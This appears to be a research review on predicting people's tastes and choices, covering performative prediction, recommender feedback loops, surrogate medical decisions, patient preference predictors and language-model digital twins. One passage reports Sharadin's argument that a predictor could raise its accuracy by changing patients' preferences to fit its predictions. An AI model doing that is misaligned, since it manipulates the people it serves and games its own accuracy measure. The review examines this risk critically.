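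In the example with 20 ratings, suppose distortion rises exactly in line with taste, so the keenest viewers inflate their ratings most. The best possible shrinkage then has an error of only 0.011, because the ratings exaggerate preferences but are otherwise accurate. If the keenest viewers instead inflate least, almost everyone ends up with a similar average rating, and the best possible error is 0.239, hardly better than the 0.25 from ignoring the ratings.

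The service can't tell from the ratings alone which situation it is in. In the example with unrelated distortion, the systematic part of the ratings had a variance of 0.55. Viewers would produce the same variance if their only distortion was to exaggerate their distance from the average taste by 48 per cent. Their ratings would also be just as consistent from one occasion to the next. But the personal average would then have an error of 0.108 instead of 0.35, and would easily beat the population average.

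## Can a more flexible model do worse even with unlimited data?

A more flexible model can do worse even with unlimited data, because people react to how a service uses their feedback. If they gave the same feedback however a service used it, unlimited data would remove many of the errors in the previous section, which came from having too few ratings, and a more flexible model would do at least as well as a simpler one. But in the music-player experiment, participants pressed the like and dislike buttons more often after reading that these would count for more. A model that relies heavily on one signal can therefore make people distort that signal more.

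### Stable and optimal points

The theory of performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows for this by making the data depend on the model. Let w stand for the model's settings, and D(w) for the data that appear once the model is in use. Risk(w, D) is the average loss of model w on data D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two things a service might aim for:

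**stable: Risk(w, D(w)) ≤ Risk(w′, D(w)) for every alternative w′**

**optimal: Risk(w, D(w)) ≤ Risk(w′, D(w′)) for every alternative w′**

A stable model doesn't change when it is refitted to the data people produce in reaction to it, like the forecast of 20 per cent documentary evenings in the first section. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce after people react to it. If people don't react, stable and optimal models are the same.

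A service can check for stability by refitting its model to current data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that optimality is much harder to check, because the service has to know how people would respond to models it has never used.

### A worked example

Suppose viewers' preferences for documentaries vary around a known mean with a variance of 1. The service has so many ratings from each viewer that the noise has averaged out, but her average rating still contains a persistent distortion. Some viewers distort upwards and others downwards, regardless of their taste, and the distortion has a standard deviation of e. The service predicts each viewer's preference by shrinkage, with weight w on her own average. Its mean squared error is

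**loss = (1 − w)² + w²e²**

The first term comes from real differences in taste that the service ignores when w is below 1. The second comes from distortion that gets into the predictions. This is the shrinkage formula from the previous section with unlimited data, except that the distortion now depends on the weight. If a viewer distorts her ratings by e, her prediction moves by w·e. If she gains w·e from this shift and loses e²/2 from the effort, her best choice is e = w, so she distorts more when her ratings get more weight.

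In data collected before anyone had a reason to distort, e is 0. A model fitted to that data has w = 1 and appears to make no errors. Once the model is in use, viewers choose e = 1 and the loss rises to 1, which is no better than predicting the mean for everybody.

Suppose the service then learns some viewers' true preferences, perhaps through a confidential study, and refits. For a given e, the best weight is 1/(1 + e²). The first refit lowers w to 0.5. Viewers then distort less, so the second refit raises it to 0.8, and the third lowers it to 0.61. The swings get smaller until w settles at 0.682.

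| How the service sets the weight | w | e after viewers react | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the mean for everyone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fits to undistorted data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retrains until nothing changes | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.318 |
| Retrains with w capped at 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.289 |

The stable weight is 0.682, and the optimal weight is 0.590. A service that retrains with no limit on the weight would therefore do worse than one capped at 0.590, even though both have unlimited data. Any cap between about 0.49 and 0.68 improves on unrestricted retraining, but a lower cap does worse because it discards too much real taste.

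An ordinary test would miss this improvement because a weight of 0.590 does better than the current model only after viewers have reacted to it. On the ratings that viewers give at the stable point, its loss is 0.330, compared with 0.318 for the current model.

The example also favors retraining by assuming that the service can learn true preferences. If the service could only test its model on new ratings, it would keep w at 1 and measure a loss of zero, while the loss against true preferences stayed at 1.

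### How bad can a stable point be?

The stable point in this example is only about 10 per cent worse than the optimal one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that a stable point can be the worst model available, even when the loss function is simple and retraining reliably converges.

The example in the proof can be described as a service promoting a genre. Let w be the amount of promotion, z the demand, and wz − w²/2 the profit. Promotion creates demand, with z = 0.75w. At w = 1, demand is 0.75 and profit is 0.25. If the service treats that demand as fixed, the best amount of promotion seems to be 0.75. But cutting promotion to that level reduces demand to 0.56 and profit to 0.14. Each refit cuts promotion by another quarter, which drives promotion, demand and profit toward zero, even though any amount of promotion would be more profitable than none.

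Miller and colleagues built this example to show what is possible, so it isn't evidence of how often real services get stuck this way. They also give conditions under which the loss after people react has a single valley, so a service making small improvements would reach the optimal point. In general, these conditions limit the reaction to half the strength at which retraining is still sure to converge. The reaction in the promotion example falls between the two limits.

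Their remedy is to estimate how the data respond to the model and account for that response when choosing the model. In the game with the viewers, a service that had tried weights of 1 and 0.5 and measured the distortion each time could work out that e = w and then choose a weight of 0.590 directly.

### Why restricting the model can help

In *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (2024), Handina and Mazumdar ask when a service would gain by limiting its choice of models. They compare the problem to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network makes everyone's journey slower. To rule out overfitting, they assume the service knows the data distribution exactly.

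They treat the service and its users as two players in a game, each trying to minimise its own loss. The players end up at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can reduce its loss by changing only its own choice. The stable point in the worked example is such an equilibrium.

Handina and Mazumdar's main theorem applies if the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, meaning that some other pair of choices would make the service better off and the users no worse off. In the worked example, if the service used a weight of 0.75 and viewers limited their distortion to 0.45, the service's loss would fall from 0.318 to 0.176, and the viewers' payoff, we − e²/2, would rise from 0.233 to 0.236. But neither side would keep to these choices, because viewers would gain by distorting more and the service would then trust them less.

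The theorem guarantees that in such a case some restriction on the service's models leads to a new equilibrium with a lower loss for the service. At the old equilibrium, a small change in the model hardly affects the loss if users behave as before, since the service has already chosen the best model for that behaviour. But the change also alters what users do, and this has a larger effect. Lowering w by 0.01 from the stable point reduces the loss by about 0.006, nearly all of it because viewers distort their behaviour less. The service would normally return gradually to its old model, so the restriction has to exclude the models it would otherwise switch to.

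The proof assumes that the game has a single equilibrium, that this equilibrium isn't at the edge of the range of models, and that users respond to changes in the model at that equilibrium. It also assumes that both losses change smoothly and are jointly convex, meaning that the loss halfway between any two pairs of choices is never above the average of the losses at those pairs. In the worked example, the service's loss stops being jointly convex once e exceeds about 0.58, and e is 0.68 at equilibrium. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example, although a cap helps there for the same reason.

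The theorem also doesn't specify which restriction to choose, and the proof constructs one using the users' loss, which a real service may not know. Handina and Mazumdar suggest trying several sets of models, letting both sides adapt to each, and dropping those that do clearly worse. They show that this finds the best set if both sides adjust in small steps. However, it requires experimenting on users, some of whom will get a poor model during the trial. The benefit may also go only to the service. In the worked example, the cap improves the predictions but cuts the viewers' payoff from 0.233 to 0.174.

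### Users who object to a feature

Handina and Mazumdar's classification example is closer to a protest. Some users object to the service using certain information about them, so they give it random data if it does and answer honestly otherwise.

Suppose a service predicts whether people will like a film. A flexible model that uses their location is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a restricted model that ignores it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If using location makes a share α of the data random, the flexible model's error rises to 0.1(1 − α) + 0.5α. The restricted model is then more accurate when α is greater than 0.25.

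This result is less damaging to flexible models than it seems, because the error includes the random answers, which nobody could predict. Uniformly random data don't change which answer is most likely for a given person. With unlimited data, the flexible model therefore makes the same predictions as before, and is still wrong only 10 per cent of the time about people who answer honestly. Keeping the flexible model would not make a service worse at learning what people like in this example, but it would if users distorted their answers in a consistent direction, as the viewers do in the worked example.

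### Anticipating the reaction

However, Handina and Mazumdar also prove that having more models to choose from never hurts a service that moves first, anticipating how users will react and committing to its model. This is because the service can always pick the model it would have used under the restriction. In the worked example, such a service would set w = 0.590 without any cap.

The flexible model does worse because the service optimises it without foresight. A cap is one way to make up for this. But even with foresight, the service must keep to its choice. Once viewers have settled at e = 0.590, a refit would favour raising w to 0.742, with a predicted loss of 0.258 instead of 0.289. A service that retrains automatically would make that change and drift back to 0.682.

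Committing to a model is also risky if the service misjudges the reaction. Suppose viewers distort twice as much as it expects, so that e = 2w. The weight of 0.590 then gives a loss of 0.652, while the stable point, w = 0.5, gives a loss of 0.5. The service would have done better to pay attention to the data.

Foresight has a different drawback when the service's predictions can change the behaviour it is predicting. The viewers' preferences were fixed in the worked example, but Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) study forecasts that affect how often an event happens in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. Suppose a viewer would choose a comedy on 60 per cent of evenings, but this share moves 30 per cent of the way towards whatever the service predicts. A prediction of 60 per cent would be exactly right. Yet the service gets a slightly lower expected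 squared error (0.238 instead of 0.240) by predicting 67.5 per cent, which raises the actual share to about 62 per cent. That prediction is off by about five points, but her choices are less evenly split and so easier to predict. If the share moved halfway towards the prediction, the best prediction would be 100 per cent, and she would watch comedies on 80 per cent of evenings.

Tsoy and colleagues find the opposite when behaviour moves away from the prediction, as it does with traffic forecasts. In the simplest version of their model, a forecaster who ignores this reaction makes more biased predictions and changes behaviour more than one who anticipates it.

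Perdomo also shows that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they produce at every level of confidence while its loss is as high as possible. For example, suppose people acted with whatever probability a service predicted. Every prediction would be correct, but a prediction of 50 per cent would have the largest squared error, so a service that minimised its error would push everyone to 0 or 100 per cent. Anticipating how people will react therefore helps a service learn what they like only if it measures its loss against their preferences rather than their later behaviour.

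### Feedback loops from honest ratings

A feedback loop can mislead a service even when people give honest feedback. In *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (2018), Schmit and Riquelme model users who each choose one item and rate it honestly. A user's enjoyment is the sum of the item's general quality, her private taste for it, which she knows beforehand, and a surprise. The platform shows a score for each item, and she picks the item for which the score plus her private taste is highest.

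Suppose there are 100 films, and each viewer has a 2 per cent chance of specially liking any one of them, which adds 1 point to her enjoyment. The film with the highest score attracts the 2 per cent of viewers who specially like it and the 13 per cent who specially like no film. Only about 13 per cent of its audience therefore specially like it, so its average rating is its quality plus 0.13. A film further down the list attracts only people who specially like it, so its average rating is its quality plus 1. This average will be higher than the top film's unless the lower film's quality is at least 0.87 points worse. If the lower film then takes the top place, its own average starts to fall.

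Schmit and Riquelme prove that this goes on for ever if the platform uses average ratings, or any score that approaches them. The estimates are statistically inconsistent, meaning they don't converge on the true quality however much data the platform collects. The proof covers all-or-nothing special likings, but simulations with three other distributions of taste gave similar results. The model also assumes that users trust the scores and consider every item, whereas real users see only a small part of the catalogue.

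Schmit and Riquelme also simulated more personalised methods. One was a regression on known features of each user and item. The other was matrix factorisation, which describes every user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts ratings from how well the lists match. Both methods gave the best recommendations after training on randomly chosen items. When the researchers trained them on ratings of items that users had picked with the help of perfect scores, the recommendations were hardly better than none, because the data covered only items that people had good reason to choose.

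In another test, Schmit and Riquelme trained a model on random items, used it to make recommendations, and retrained it on the ratings that followed. This harmed both methods, but matrix factorisation more. They suggest that feedback loops may affect it more severely than the simpler linear model. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the two simulations also differed in the number of items, the noise and the origin of users' private tastes. Matrix factorisation also had to estimate about nine numbers per user from 40 ratings, so limited data may explain some of its poor performance.

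### Preferences that drift towards what people see

So far the viewer's taste has stayed the same, but recommendations may change it. Suppose she would choose comedies on 60 per cent of evenings, but the service wrongly estimates 90 per cent and makes 90 per cent of its recommendations comedies. Each month, her new taste is a weighted average of what the service showed her (30 per cent) and her old taste (70 per cent). After a month she chooses comedies on 69 per cent of evenings. If the service refits to this and shows her 69 per cent comedies, her taste stays there. The service's predictions are then correct, and collecting more data will not reveal the original 60 per cent.

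The outcome is different if something pulls her back towards her original taste, as in Tsoy and colleagues' formula for how behaviour responds to predictions. Suppose 30 per cent of her new taste comes from what she saw, 50 per cent from her previous taste and 20 per cent from the original 60 per cent. She still reaches 69 per cent after a month, but from then on the gap between her taste and the original 60 per cent shrinks by a fifth every month, even if the service just refits to what she watches. A temporary mistake therefore does lasting harm only if nothing pulls tastes back, and most studies of displayed ratings are too short to show whether anything does.

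Whether the drift is an error is also debatable. If θ is what she would choose without being influenced, it is still 60 per cent. But she may now sincerely enjoy more comedies, and a service that tried to restore her old taste would also be influencing her.

### When creators react instead of viewers

Content creators also respond to a platform's model, and their response can favour a more flexible model. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) examines how strongly a platform should regularise its estimates of users' tastes, which here means shrinking them towards zero. It compares a platform with a fixed catalogue to one where creators change what they make to match those estimates.

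They find that the best amount of regularisation is generally lower when creators compete. The difference appears mainly for users who prefer popular content. For users with niche tastes, the best amount is small with or without competition. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments with film ratings from MovieLens and product reviews from Amazon.

A small calculation with their formula suggests a reason. Suppose a platform has 90 mainstream items and 10 niche ones, and a user's true taste is 0.8 for mainstream content and 0.6 for niche. With a regularisation strength of 10 and no noise, the estimates are 0.72 and 0.30, because the niche estimate rests on less evidence and is shrunk more. If the catalogue is fixed, this does no harm, since mainstream items still rank first, as they should. But creators who can mix the two styles will aim at the estimated taste and make content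 that is too mainstream for this user. She gets about 3 per cent less value from it than from content that matched her true taste.

This doesn't contradict the case for a cap in the worked example. Wang and colleagues assume that users' feedback contains only random noise, so relying on it more doesn't encourage anyone to distort it. Their platform also accounts for the creators' reaction when it chooses the regularisation. On a platform where viewers exaggerate and creators chase the estimates, the two reactions move the best weight in opposite directions, and neither model shows which effect would be stronger.

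## Does knowing a person's past choices beat knowing the average?

Jokes are a convenient test case because people disagree about them and can rate many in one sitting. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) used ratings from Jester, a website where visitors scored 100 jokes from −10 (not funny) to +10 (funny). Of its 73,421 raters, 14,116 had scored every joke. With these complete records, which are rare, the researchers could hide some of a person's ratings, predict them in several ways and compare the predictions with the actual ratings.

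All the methods predict a person's rating from other people's ratings, but they differ in whose ratings count. Analytis and colleagues explain them with an invented example. Sofia has rated three superhero films, and five friends have rated the same three as well as *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*, which she hasn't seen. Her similarity to each friend is the correlation between their ratings of the three shared films. The last two columns show each method's scores for the unseen films.

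| Method | Whose ratings count | *Batman* | *Fantastic Four* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crowd | All five friends equally | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Similar crowd | Friends with a positive correlation, equally | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Similarity-weighted crowd | All friends, weighted by correlation | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Clique | The two most similar friends | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Doppelgänger | The single most similar friend | 2.0 | 2.5 |

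Only the doppelgänger method favours *Fantastic Four*. It relies on Bob, whose ratings match Sofia's exactly on the three films they both rated. But two other friends' ratings also correlate with hers at more than 0.9, and they gave *Batman* 5 points, while Bob gave it 2. Three films are too few to show which of these friends shares her taste.

The whole crowd is an aggregate method, while the similarity-weighted crowd, clique and doppelgänger depend heavily on Sofia's own record. The similar crowd is close to a plain average because it leaves out only people who seem to have opposite tastes.

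### How many jokes does it take?

Analytis and colleagues randomly divided 14,000 of the raters into communities of 250. They set aside 25 jokes for testing and measured similarity on 5 to 75 of the others. They then used each method to predict which joke a person had rated higher in each of the 300 possible pairs of test jokes, and repeated the procedure 2,000 times. The clique had ten members.

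With data on only a few jokes, the whole crowd and the similar crowd predicted best, and one of them was the best method for more than four fifths of people. The similarity-weighted crowd and the clique overtook the whole crowd after about 15 jokes. The weighted crowd overtook the similar crowd after about 20 jokes, and the clique did so after about 35. After 75 jokes, the simple averages were still the best choice for 10 per cent of people. The doppelgänger was the best method for almost no one.

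Similarity is slow to improve predictions because it's hard to measure. People's tastes in jokes correlated at only 0.11 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between pairs. A correlation estimated from 15 jokes has a standard error of about 0.26, twice that spread, so much of the apparent difference between a good match and a bad one is chance. A weighted average can still use such estimates, because errors in the weights of 249 people partly cancel. But the single best match out of 249 is likely to be someone whose similarity was overestimated by chance. For the same reason, the best clique size was about 100 people when there were few shared jokes and about 30 when there were many.

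The figure of 15 jokes is an average over very different people. The whole crowd predicted more than 70 per cent of pairs correctly for people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than chance for people whose tastes ran against the majority's. The clique was the best method for this second group, even with little experience. For mainstream people who were about equally similar to everyone else, no amount of experience in the simulation made similarity worth using.

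A service would therefore benefit from knowing early whether someone's taste is typical. *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, a study of people's ratings of everyday scenes, objects and sounds, found that typicality is systematic and not an accident of past experience. If so, a few ratings in one area might help show how far to trust the average for that person in another, but nobody has tried this with the jokes.

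The joke study tests predictions of ratings, which may differ from amusement. If a visitor adds two points to every joke, this does no harm, because it changes neither her correlations with other people nor the order of her own ratings. But if she marks down offensive jokes that make her laugh, because the site keeps her scores, she will resemble other people who do the same. Their ratings will then correctly predict her marked-down ratings, not what makes her laugh.

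### What makes a good crowd?

Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (*The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, 2018) asked when other people's opinions help someone predict her own enjoyment. In their model, the benefit depends on how much her liking varies between items, how similar the crowd's tastes are to hers, and how much the crowd's members differ from each other.

A standard formula shows why similarity and diversity pull in opposite directions. Let c be the average correlation between her taste and that of each crowd member, and d the average correlation between the members themselves. If everyone's ratings are equally spread out, the average of k members correlates with her taste at

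**c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)d)**

For the jokes, c and d are both 0.11, so one random person's ratings correlate with hers at 0.11. The correlation rises to 0.25 for the average of ten people, 0.27 for 15 and 0.33 for 249. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten or fifteen people.

When predicting a person's tastes from the average of other people's, choosing people more similar to her helps less if they are also similar to each other. If ten people's tastes each correlate with hers at 0.2 and with each other at 0.5, their average correlates with hers at 0.27, hardly better than the average of ten strangers. If they correlate with each other at only 0.2, their average correlates with hers at 0.38. A group of friends who all like the same things may therefore be a poor guide to the tastes of even someone who gets on well with them.

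According to IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, a business school's summary of the research, 108 people rated pieces of music in one experiment. In another, participants watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, then watched and rated them a week later. In both experiments, simple averages of other participants' judgements predicted a person's tastes well, and 10 to 15 people could be enough. The summary recommends listening to almost anyone about something unfamiliar, but to people with similar tastes about something familiar. This fits the joke study, although being familiar with an item isn't the same as having many ratings on record.

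People seem to combine their own experience with other people's in a sensible way. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2023), in *Social learning with a grain of salt*, had 128 participants search grids for points in groups of four. Each person's grid was different, but the grids correlated at about 0.6, and everyone could see the others' choices and scores. The model that best described their behaviour treats another person's result as a noisier version of one's own, which resembles shrinkage. In simulated competitions, it also displaced models that copied others more directly, whatever mix of models the researchers started with. However, the participants were collecting points, so the scores they saw were accurate, while restaurant reviews may not be.

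### The re-tests of recommender systems

Commercial recommenders have much more data than a community of 250, and in the late 2010s many researchers reported that neural networks used it better than older methods did. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 such systems and succeeded with reasonable effort for only seven. Simpler methods, once carefully tuned, often beat six of those seven. Similarly, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) found that matrix factorisation with well-chosen settings outperformed a neural method designed to improve on it.

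These re-tests are evidence against needless flexibility but not against personalisation, because most of the simple methods were personalised too. Nearest-neighbour methods work much like the clique, and matrix factorisation gives every user her own set of numbers. The re-tests also covered systems that are now old, so they can't settle how today's much larger models compare.

### What would the patient have wanted?

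A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient which treatment she wants. If she left no instructions, most US states direct the doctor to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard, called substituted judgment, assumes that people who know the patient well can predict her decision.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients chose treatments for hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 answers, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than those assigned by law,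 and several studies found that doctors did worse.

Talking about treatment beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate either. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations only make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. If so, the conversations make surrogates more confident without improving their knowledge of what the patient wants.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude aggregate method. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and refuses it otherwise. This rule uses the medical situation but nothing about the patient. In the scenarios where they could compare it with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both did better than 68 per cent, probably because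 these scenarios were easier. The researchers had to use some judgement in applying the rule, because many scenarios described the outlook in words without probabilities.

Surrogates may do no better than the rule because they rely on their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and predict their partners' decisions. Participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they themselves would. This resembles the doppelgänger method, which relies on one person who seems similar. Relying on their own preferences works if couples agree, but it makes little use of what surrogates know about the patient.

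Some of the errors are probably unavoidable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably. If such a change means reversing an answer, even a perfect record of patients' earlier answers would predict only about 70 per cent of their later ones.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two equally accurate methods can fail different people. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it. If a rule predicts refusal for everyone, all 20 patients who want the treatment go without it. A surrogate who is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the patient wants, also makes 20 mistakes, but only 4 of them leave a patient without wanted treatment. In the other 16, the surrogate requests treatment that the patient would have refused. Someone who considers one of these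 mistakes much worse than the other shouldn't choose between the methods on accuracy alone.

Combining the two doesn't necessarily increase the number of correct decisions. If the surrogate in this example also predicts refusal, the chance that the patient would refuse rises to 94 per cent. If the surrogate predicts that the patient wants treatment, the chance of refusal is 50 per cent, so the doctor gains nothing by switching to treatment. The combination does show which cases are uncertain, and it would improve decisions if surrogates could tell when they were likely to be right.

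### Predictions from groups of similar patients

Shalowitz and colleagues expected that a method using patients' characteristics would do better than their crude rule. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, large surveys would record people's preferences in hypothetical medical situations, along with their age, religion, education, health, values and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want.

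In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first machine-learning predictor of patients' preferences. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another added the kind of information found in health records, and a third used richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did, with a highest accuracy of 70.6 per cent.

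This is fairly direct evidence that statistical prediction can beat personal acquaintance, since the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers. It doesn't show how much the personal information contributed, because even the demographic model beat the partners. The third model has more information about each person but applies the same learned weights to everyone, so it isn't strictly an individual model. Its 70.6 per cent accuracy is only impressive if opinion was fairly evenly divided. If 68 per cent of participants had wanted resuscitation, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

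### Does it disrespect a patient to treat her as an average?

Several philosophers object to the Patient Preference Predictor even if it is accurate. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong version of the objection, on which a decision made for a patient should rest only on the reasons, values and evidence that she considered or would have considered. If a woman would refuse a feeding tube because of her faith, but doctors withhold it because most women her age refuse, she gets the right treatment for reasons that are not her own. Patients may also care how others make the decision, and some might prefer a daughter's mistaken guess to a computer's correct one.

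The main question is whether substituted judgment aims at the right result or at a decision made in the right way. People who care mainly about the result can answer that a less accurate method will more often impose treatments the patient didn't want, which doesn't respect the patient either. Surrogates who project their own preferences also aren't using the patient's reasons. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they want a surrogate or the predictor to decide. This would resolve the objection for anyone who makes that choice, but most of the patients in question left no instructions.

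Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised predictor, a medical version of the digital twin. They would further train a language model on a patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and questionnaire answers so that it could answer as the patient would. The model could in principle predict that a young woman would want tube feeding even if most women like her would not.

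No one yet knows whether a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) would work. Its supporters acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they haven't completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. A critical paper, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that training on a person's writing makes a language model copy her tone, her vocabulary and the views she often expressed. But few people write about ventilators in their emails, and where her writing gives no guidance, the model has to fall back on patterns in everyone else's, which is the group data that the critics originally objected to. People also write social media posts for an audience, so a model trained on them would learn how she presented herself as well as what she valued.

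### How much do a patient's earlier choices help?

Answers to direct questions are more promising than emails. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well models could predict which of two patients a person would give a kidney to. Small neural networks fitted to 20 of a person's choices predicted her other choices with 82 per cent accuracy, or 76 per cent when she could also remain undecided. Language models shown the same 20 examples hardly improved. A person's past choices can contain useful information that a language model doesn't pick up from examples alone. But people agree about many such cases, so a model fitted to everyone's choices might also have been right most of the time.

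In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70 per cent of treatment choices correctly in two experiments. In another, it was 53 per cent accurate after seeing 5 sample answers, little better than a coin toss, and 64 per cent accurate after seeing 10, with little improvement after that. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe the earlier data as homogeneous, meaning that the patients had similar preferences. With such patients, a model can do well by learning the average, and any patient's answers would help it about equally.

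*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a personal predictor. The researchers asked 15 people to train an AI agent to represent them in planning their future care, and report 86.7 per cent agreement with it. With so few participants, this is an early sign at best. Agreement is also an easier test than prediction. The choice blindness experiments showed that people often defend choices they never made, so some participants may have accepted answers from the agent that they wouldn't have given themselves.

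### Accuracy gained by changing the patient

Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, argues that performative prediction raises a moral problem in medicine. Deep learning rewards accuracy and normally places no limit on how a model achieves it. If patients see predictions about their preferences, a model could therefore become more accurate by changing those preferences to match its predictions.

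Sharadin imagines a doctor whose software predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. When the patient asks for surgery, the doctor offers gruesome pictures of surgical accidents to protect the software's accuracy score. Sharadin accepts that predictions will sometimes influence patients as a side effect, but he rules out changing their preferences in order to improve accuracy. Since researchers have no reliable way to show that a model lacks an incentive to do this, he concludes that they shouldn't yet test such predictors on patients.

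The argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning from patients who have seen its predictions, and weaker for the predictors researchers have built. Starke and colleagues trained theirs on survey answers people had already given. Its predictions couldn't change those answers, so training couldn't reward it for influencing people. A prediction made after a patient loses capacity also can't change what she wanted before. The danger would return if people used a predictor while still healthy. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that it could draft people's advance directives, which record their wishes, for them to approve or edit. Someone with no firm view might approve the draft, and her recorded preference would then come partly from the model.

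As with displayed film ratings, the predictor's measured accuracy would then rise even if the model had not improved. Researchers can avoid this by recording people's answers before showing them a prediction. The studies of surrogates did something similar by questioning patients and relatives separately. Earp and colleagues propose the same kind of comparison for a personalised predictor. They would also study people close to losing capacity, using their earlier data to predict what they want shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

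## Do language-model copies of individuals predict them better than demographics?

A digital twin is a language model given one person's past answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. It can use hundreds of answers on unrelated subjects, and nobody has to decide beforehand which of them matter. Twins are therefore among the most detailed models of individuals in use. Several companies sell simulated respondents to market researchers.

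### How to build and score a twin

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, and included classic experiments from behavioural economics and 40 offers of products at random prices. The researchers held back 88 questions from the experiments and the product offers. They gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini the rest of each person's questions and answers as plain text in its prompt, and asked it to answer the held-out questions as that person.

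A yes-or-no prediction scores 1 if it matches the person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. On a numerical scale, the score is 1 minus the error as a fraction of the range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the prediction scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure is generous, because a program that always predicted 4 would score 0.71 on average if people's answers were spread evenly over that scale.

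The twins averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy across 17 tasks, while random guessing scored 59.2 per cent. Toubia and colleagues also tried other language models, shorter summaries of each person, and fine-tuning (further training on examples). All versions scored between 68 and 72 per cent.

### How 0.72 becomes 0.88

In the fourth round, participants answered the held-out questions again, and their new answers matched their old ones with an accuracy of 81.7 per cent. Dividing the twins' accuracy by this figure, to allow for the noise in people's answers, gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.88.

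But normalised accuracy makes even weak predictions look good. Random guessing has a normalised accuracy of 0.592/0.817, or 0.72. The twins' accuracy was only about 56 per cent of the way from random guessing to the retest.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose someone says she would buy a certain juice 80 per cent of the times she is asked. Two of her answers will agree 68 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80 per cent of the time, giving it a normalised accuracy of 1.18.

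### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the personal history contributes by comparing twins with a model that lacks it. The researchers invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and misinformation, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 predicted their answers using their full profile, only 14 demographic facts, or no information about them. For each of 164 outcomes, the researchers calculated the correlation between predictions and answers across people. The table shows the averages of these correlations.

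| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random guessing) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full profile raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.37). Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version had an average correlation above 0.232. *Science Advances* has since published the study, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

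### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

Accuracy measures how close predictions are to people's answers, while correlation measures whether people with higher predictions also give higher answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one given their full profiles might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the predictions from full profiles rank the two people correctly.

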